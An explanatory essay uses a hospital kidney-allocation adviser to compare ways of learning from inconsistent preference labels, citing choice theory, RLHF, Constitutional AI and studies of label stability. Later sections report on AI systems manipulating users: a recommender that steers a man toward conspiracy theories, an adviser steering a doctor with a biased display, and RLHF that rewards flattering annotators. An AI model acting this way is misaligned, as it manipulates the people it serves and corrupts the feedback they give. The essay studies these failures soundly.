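A doctor who decides which patient should get a kidney is also choosing for somebody else. Suppose a hospital is building an AI adviser for these decisions and asks two doctors to choose between the same two patients in ten sessions each. Patient A has waited six years for a kidney and would gain 8 years of life. Patient B has waited one year and would gain 12. Dr Mensah picks A in six sessions, favouring equity because A has waited longer, and B in the other four, favouring efficiency because B would gain more. Dr Lind favours efficiency and picks B every time. The hospital has to turn these twenty answers into a learning target.

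### The most frequent or the latest answer

If the hospital takes each doctor's most frequent answer, Mensah's vote goes to A and Lind's to B, which is a tie. If it pools all twenty answers, B wins by 14 to 6. Pooling gives Lind more influence because he always answers B, while most of Mensah's answers cancel out. The hospital would need a reason to give less weight to a doctor who feels torn.

Six out of ten is also weak evidence that Mensah leans towards A. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 75% of the time.

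Taking the latest answer makes sense if Mensah has changed her mind. If she picked A in the first six sessions and B in the last four, she probably has. But if her answers alternate irregularly, the latest one depends on when the hospital stopped asking.

People sometimes ask in advance for a later answer to be disregarded. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either defeat the purpose of her first instruction or override what she wants now.

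### Only what never reverses

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on the choices that don't conflict. On their definition, option $x$ ranks above option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ with } x,y\in X$$

$X$ is the set of available options, and $C(X,d)$ contains the ones the person is willing to choose. The ancillary condition $d$ is a feature of the occasion, such as the order of the options or the time of day, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant. $G$ contains the choice situations the planner takes guidance from.

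For Lind, B ranks above A. For Mensah, neither ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when the other was available. The relation can still rule out options. If the hospital adds Patient C, who has waited one year and would gain only 3 years, and neither doctor ever picks C, then A and B both rank above C for both doctors. The adviser would learn not to recommend C, but not how to choose between A and B.

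Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under this relation, whatever Mensah picks in a situation that counts remains one of her acceptable options. They also prove that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs.

The relation also can't contain a cycle, as long as the person sometimes chooses from all the options at once. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. With all three on offer, Mensah couldn't pick B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available, yet she has to pick one. This proof doesn't cover datasets that contain only choices between pairs, as many preference datasets do. In such a dataset, if she always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, every option would rank below another.

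A more practical problem is that a single slip permanently removes a ranking. If Lind clicks the wrong patient 2% of the time, each pair he feels sure about has an 18% chance of becoming unranked within ten sessions and an 87% chance within a hundred, so the hospital would learn less about his ranking the more often it asked. For each controversial pair in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, fewer than half the participants gave the same answer every time, so the relation would leave that pair unranked for most of them.

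Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to remove some situations from $G$. For example, if Mensah picked B only at the end of night shifts, the hospital could exclude those sessions, and A would then rank above B for her. But someone could argue that she thinks more clearly about years of life when she is too tired to feel sorry for A. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle such disputes, and want planners to state and justify any exclusions.

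The relation is more informative when the options vary by degrees. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to the arbitrary starting numbers that Ariely and colleagues studied. Suppose someone asks for at least 40 cents to hear an unpleasant noise after seeing a low number, and at least 60 cents after seeing a high one. Accepting 70 cents ranks above refusing it, and refusing 30 cents ranks above accepting it, whichever number the person saw. Accepting and refusing are unranked only for offers between 40 and 60 cents.

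### What the doctor would want if she knew more

The hospital could try to work out what Mensah would choose if she were better informed and had thought for longer, and use that instead of her actual answers. This requires a model of her mistakes as well as her answers. The approach works well when the mistake is factual. If she picked A only because she misread B's gain as 8 years, few people would object to an adviser that used her corrected answer.

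Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes in themselves and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach pictures a rational agent with coherent preferences trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They add that nobody explains the agent's psychology or shows that the agent exists.

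One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Receiving the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

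Mensah's answers conflict in the same way. She may have known every fact in all ten sessions, but paid more attention to A's long wait in six of them and to B's extra years in four. Imagining her with perfect attention doesn't help, because we would have to know how much attention each fact deserves, which is what she is trying to decide.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff for the same quantity has presumably made a mistake. But that judgement relies on a ranking by price that doesn't depend on the customer. There is no similar ranking of kidney patients that both doctors accept.

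*The econ within or the econ above* replies that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This may answer the charge of bad psychology, but the hospital still wouldn't know which patient to choose. Mensah could make her attitudes fit together by always favouring equity, always favouring efficiency, or adopting a rule for trading them off.

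Another approach is to give more weight to careful decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as making rational use of limited time and thought, so that answers given after longer deliberation count for more. But Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so this method could give extra weight to those departures. People may take longer because they are thinking harder, or only because they find the question harder that day.

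### Remaining uncertain about the reward function

A system can also keep several possible reward functions instead of committing to one, update their probabilities as answers come in, and ask for help when the probabilities are too close together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include this kind of humility in their account of a good assistant.

The result depends on the list of possibilities the adviser considers. Suppose it has only two: Mensah values equity and picks A 80% of the time, or she values efficiency and picks B 80% of the time. If the adviser starts with even odds, her ten answers raise the probability that she values equity to 94%. After a hundred sessions with the same 60/40 split, the odds that she values equity are about a trillion to one, even though she still picks B in four sessions out of ten.

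Adding a third possibility, that Mensah cares about both and picks A 60% of the time, fixes the prediction. After a hundred sessions, the adviser would be confident that this describes how she behaves, but it still wouldn't know who should get the kidney. Asking her again is useful if she knows something the adviser doesn't, but here she has no settled answer to give.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a more promising idea, which is to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs the standards against each other, and then decides. Mensah may say in every session that A has the stronger claim from waiting and that B has more to gain. Only the weighing changes. The adviser could learn her steady evaluations and keep two scores for each patient instead of one:

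| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A beats C on both scores, and B beats C on one and ties on the other, so the adviser can rule out C. The adviser can also explain why A and B are hard to compare, which the ranking from Bernheim and Rangel's relation doesn't show. But the kidney has to go to someone, so a person or a rule still has to weigh the two scores.

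### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They think a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that RLHF already works this way in practice. When annotators say which reply is more helpful, they are usually judging it against a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their answers are the system's evidence about that standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that developers collect the evidence at one point in time, so the system continues to optimise for that snapshot while people and the world change.

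In the kidney case, the hospital would ask the doctors what counts as good advice instead of which patient they prefer. Mensah and Lind might both approve of a reply that states how long each patient has waited and how much each would gain, explains the hospital's policy, and leaves the decision to the transplant team. Mensah might approve of it in all ten sessions, even though she changes her mind about the patients. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of an assistant that recognises hard choices and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

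The doctors may still disagree about the standard. The psychiatrists in the mental health study disagreed about whether a chatbot had to remind users that it was an AI, which is a question about how a chatbot should do its job. And if the hospital wants a system that allocates kidneys itself, leaving the decision to the team is no longer an option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the standards collectively.

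They also question whose judgements should count. In some cases, they suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, partly because those people often know more about the harm. Neither Mensah nor Lind is waiting for a kidney. Patients might weigh a long wait differently, although someone who has waited six years also has a personal interest in the answer.

### Written principles

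The hospital could write down its standard. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this method, and a collective version that draws its principles from public input, as steps towards making standards the explicit target.

The target could be a written principle, such as "Give the kidney to the patient who has waited longest, unless another would gain at least twice as many years." A has waited longest and B would gain only 1.5 times as many years as A, so the adviser recommends A in every session. Patients can read the rule and object to it, which they can't easily do with a reward model's scores.

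But with a threshold of 1.4 instead of 2, the same rule would always recommend B. The hospital could estimate the threshold from the doctors' choices, but Mensah's would give only a rough range, and Lind's might show no point at which he switches to equity. It could avoid setting a number by writing "unless another patient would gain substantially more". Both doctors might sign that and still disagree about A and B, but the wording would hide their disagreement until the adviser had to apply it.

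### A direct test with kidney choices

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tested whether measuring how consistently each person answers repeated questions helps to predict people's choices. They used two sets of repeated kidney-allocation choices, one from 30 people and one from 80. They compared separate models for each individual, a single model for the whole group, and a group model that also received the consistency measure. They trained each type with three standard methods: random forests, XGBoost (which also combines decision trees) and a small neural network.

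| Dataset and method | Individual models | Group model | Group model with stability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, XGBoost | 91.93% | 91.53% | 91.74% |
| First, random forest | 91.49% | 90.04% | 89.94% |
| First, neural network | 91.73% | 90.12% | 90.30% |
| Second, XGBoost | 89.85% | 90.88% | 90.92% |
| Second, random forest | 89.27% | 88.94% | 89.07% |
| Second, neural network | 88.82% | 86.98% | 86.32% |

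The individual models were the most accurate in five of the six comparisons. The exception was XGBoost on the second dataset, where they were about one percentage point less accurate than either group model. Sheraz and colleagues still conclude that the individual models consistently outperformed the others.

The stability measure made little difference. It raised the group model's accuracy in four cases, by at most 0.21 points, and lowered it in two, by up to 0.66 points. These results don't show whether a developer should train only on stable people, because the model with the stability measure still learned from everyone. Sheraz and colleagues also tried excluding people below various levels of stability, but they don't report how accurate the resulting models were.

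The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Each session repeated the same six pairs, and the researchers don't describe keeping repeats of a pair together when they split the answers into training and test sets. A model could therefore have been trained on a person's answer to a pair and then tested on the same pair.

In the later and larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that individual models made far fewer errors for stable people than for unstable ones. That is useful for forecasting, but it would be a mistake to choose a target by how accurately it can be predicted. In the hospital, the best fixed prediction for each doctor is right 60% of the time for Mensah and 100% of the time for Lind, an average of 80%. Predicting B for both doctors would be right 70% of the time. If the hospital drops Mensah because she is unstable, accuracy rises to 100%, but the hospital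 loses the only doctor who ever gave weight to A's long wait.

Researchers can use accuracy to answer narrower questions. If a model predicts Mensah's choices better when its inputs include how long she has been on shift, her choices probably depend on tiredness or something related to it. To find out whether stable labels make a better target, researchers would need to compare models on something other than labels, such as whether doctors and patients still approve of the resulting decisions a year later.

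### When the adviser changes the doctors

So far, the doctors' answers have not depended on the adviser. Once doctors use it every day, it may influence the preferences it learns from. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting a person's reward function change with their "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, and the person's view of what the system should have done may differ between states.

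Their main example is a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it also makes him like them, so each later one scores 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore show him conspiracy theories despite the initial loss, if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The hospital's adviser could do something similar. Suppose that each month it uses either a neutral screen or a steering screen, which displays years of life gained in very large type. At first, Mensah rates the neutral screen 6 and the steering screen −2. After a month of steering, she thinks mainly in terms of years gained, and rates the steering screen 10 and the neutral one 4. A month with the neutral screen would return her to her original view.

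Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such situations. Over twelve months, they would treat Mensah as follows, if doing nothing means using the neutral screen:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Preferred screen | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Mensah's at each moment | Steering (108 against 72) | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Mensah's at the end, applied to the whole year | Steering (120 against 72) | Ignores her earlier objections |
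| Initial reward | Mensah's at the start | Neutral (72 against −24) | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the adviser | Neutral | Gives up on helping her improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | Mensah's at each moment, if the adviser leaves her views as they would have been | Neutral | May permit little beyond inaction |
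| Myopic reward | Mensah's for the current month only | Neutral | Misses costs that appear later, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of her that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her the adviser could produce | Neutral | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, a cautious proposal, accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

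Most of these objectives keep the neutral screen, which seems right if the large type is manipulative. But the large type may have helped Mensah notice how much B stood to gain, which she had been overlooking. In that case the neutral screen would look like the mistake, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

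The initial-reward objective also depends on Mensah's state at the start. If another program had steered her before the adviser arrived, the adviser would keep steering her under this objective, because her starting self would rate a year of steering at 120 and a year of the neutral screen at 48.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF for chatbots resembles the final-reward objective, since annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. This gives a chatbot an incentive to flatter or persuade the annotator. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

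Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose five limits on how they do it:

- A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't come into lasting conflict.
- The person should endorse the outcome when looking back.
- Their preferences shouldn't shift too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- Factual errors that affect their preferences shouldn't increase.
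- When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran propose these limits as a framework and haven't yet tested them in an experiment. In Mensah's case, the first two could allow the steering. If she stops caring about A's wait, she has less internal conflict, and by the end of the year she endorses what happened. Showing her a true number in large type may not increase factual error either. The limit on how far her preferences may shift is the most likely to stop the adviser, but only if someone has set a baseline and a maximum. Kanwal and Tran don't specify either one, or how to measure the shift, and they acknowledge that these choices involve normative commitments.

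### Consistency that comes from the adviser

An adviser can also make people more consistent without learning anything about what they value. Suppose the hospital trains the adviser on the pooled answers, which favour B by 14 to 6, and it starts recommending B to both doctors. In each session, each doctor has a five in six chance of following the recommendation and otherwise decides as before. Mensah's chance of picking A falls from 60% to 10%, while Lind continues to pick B every time.

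The last column shows what would happen if the hospital had programmed the adviser to recommend A instead, and both doctors followed it equally often:

| | No recommendation | Adviser recommends B | Adviser recommends A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same doctor match, on average | 76% | 91% | 80% |
| The two doctors give the same answer | 40% | 90% | 79% |
| The best fixed prediction for each doctor is right, on average | 80% | 95% | 88% |
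| Share of answers that favour A | 30% | 5% | 88% |

Whichever patient the adviser recommends, the doctors agree more with themselves and with each other, and their answers become easier to predict. The two advisers would give the kidney to different patients most of the time, but a developer who looked only at the first three rows would think the labels had improved in both cases.

Retraining would strengthen the effect. If the hospital collects new labels while the adviser recommends B, 95% of them will favour B, up from 70%, and the next version's training data will support A even less. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence of similar convergence elsewhere. Recommender systems have narrowed what people choose without making them more satisfied, and generative AI tools have improved individuals' creative work while making it less diverse overall.

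The hospital could test for this by hiding the recommendation in a random selection of sessions. If Mensah goes back to picking A about 60% of the time, the extra consistency came from the recommendation. If she keeps picking B, the adviser may have changed her views, or she may have changed them for reasons of her own. To tell which, the hospital would need a comparison group of similar doctors who had never used the adviser, and it would have to set that group aside before introducing the adviser.
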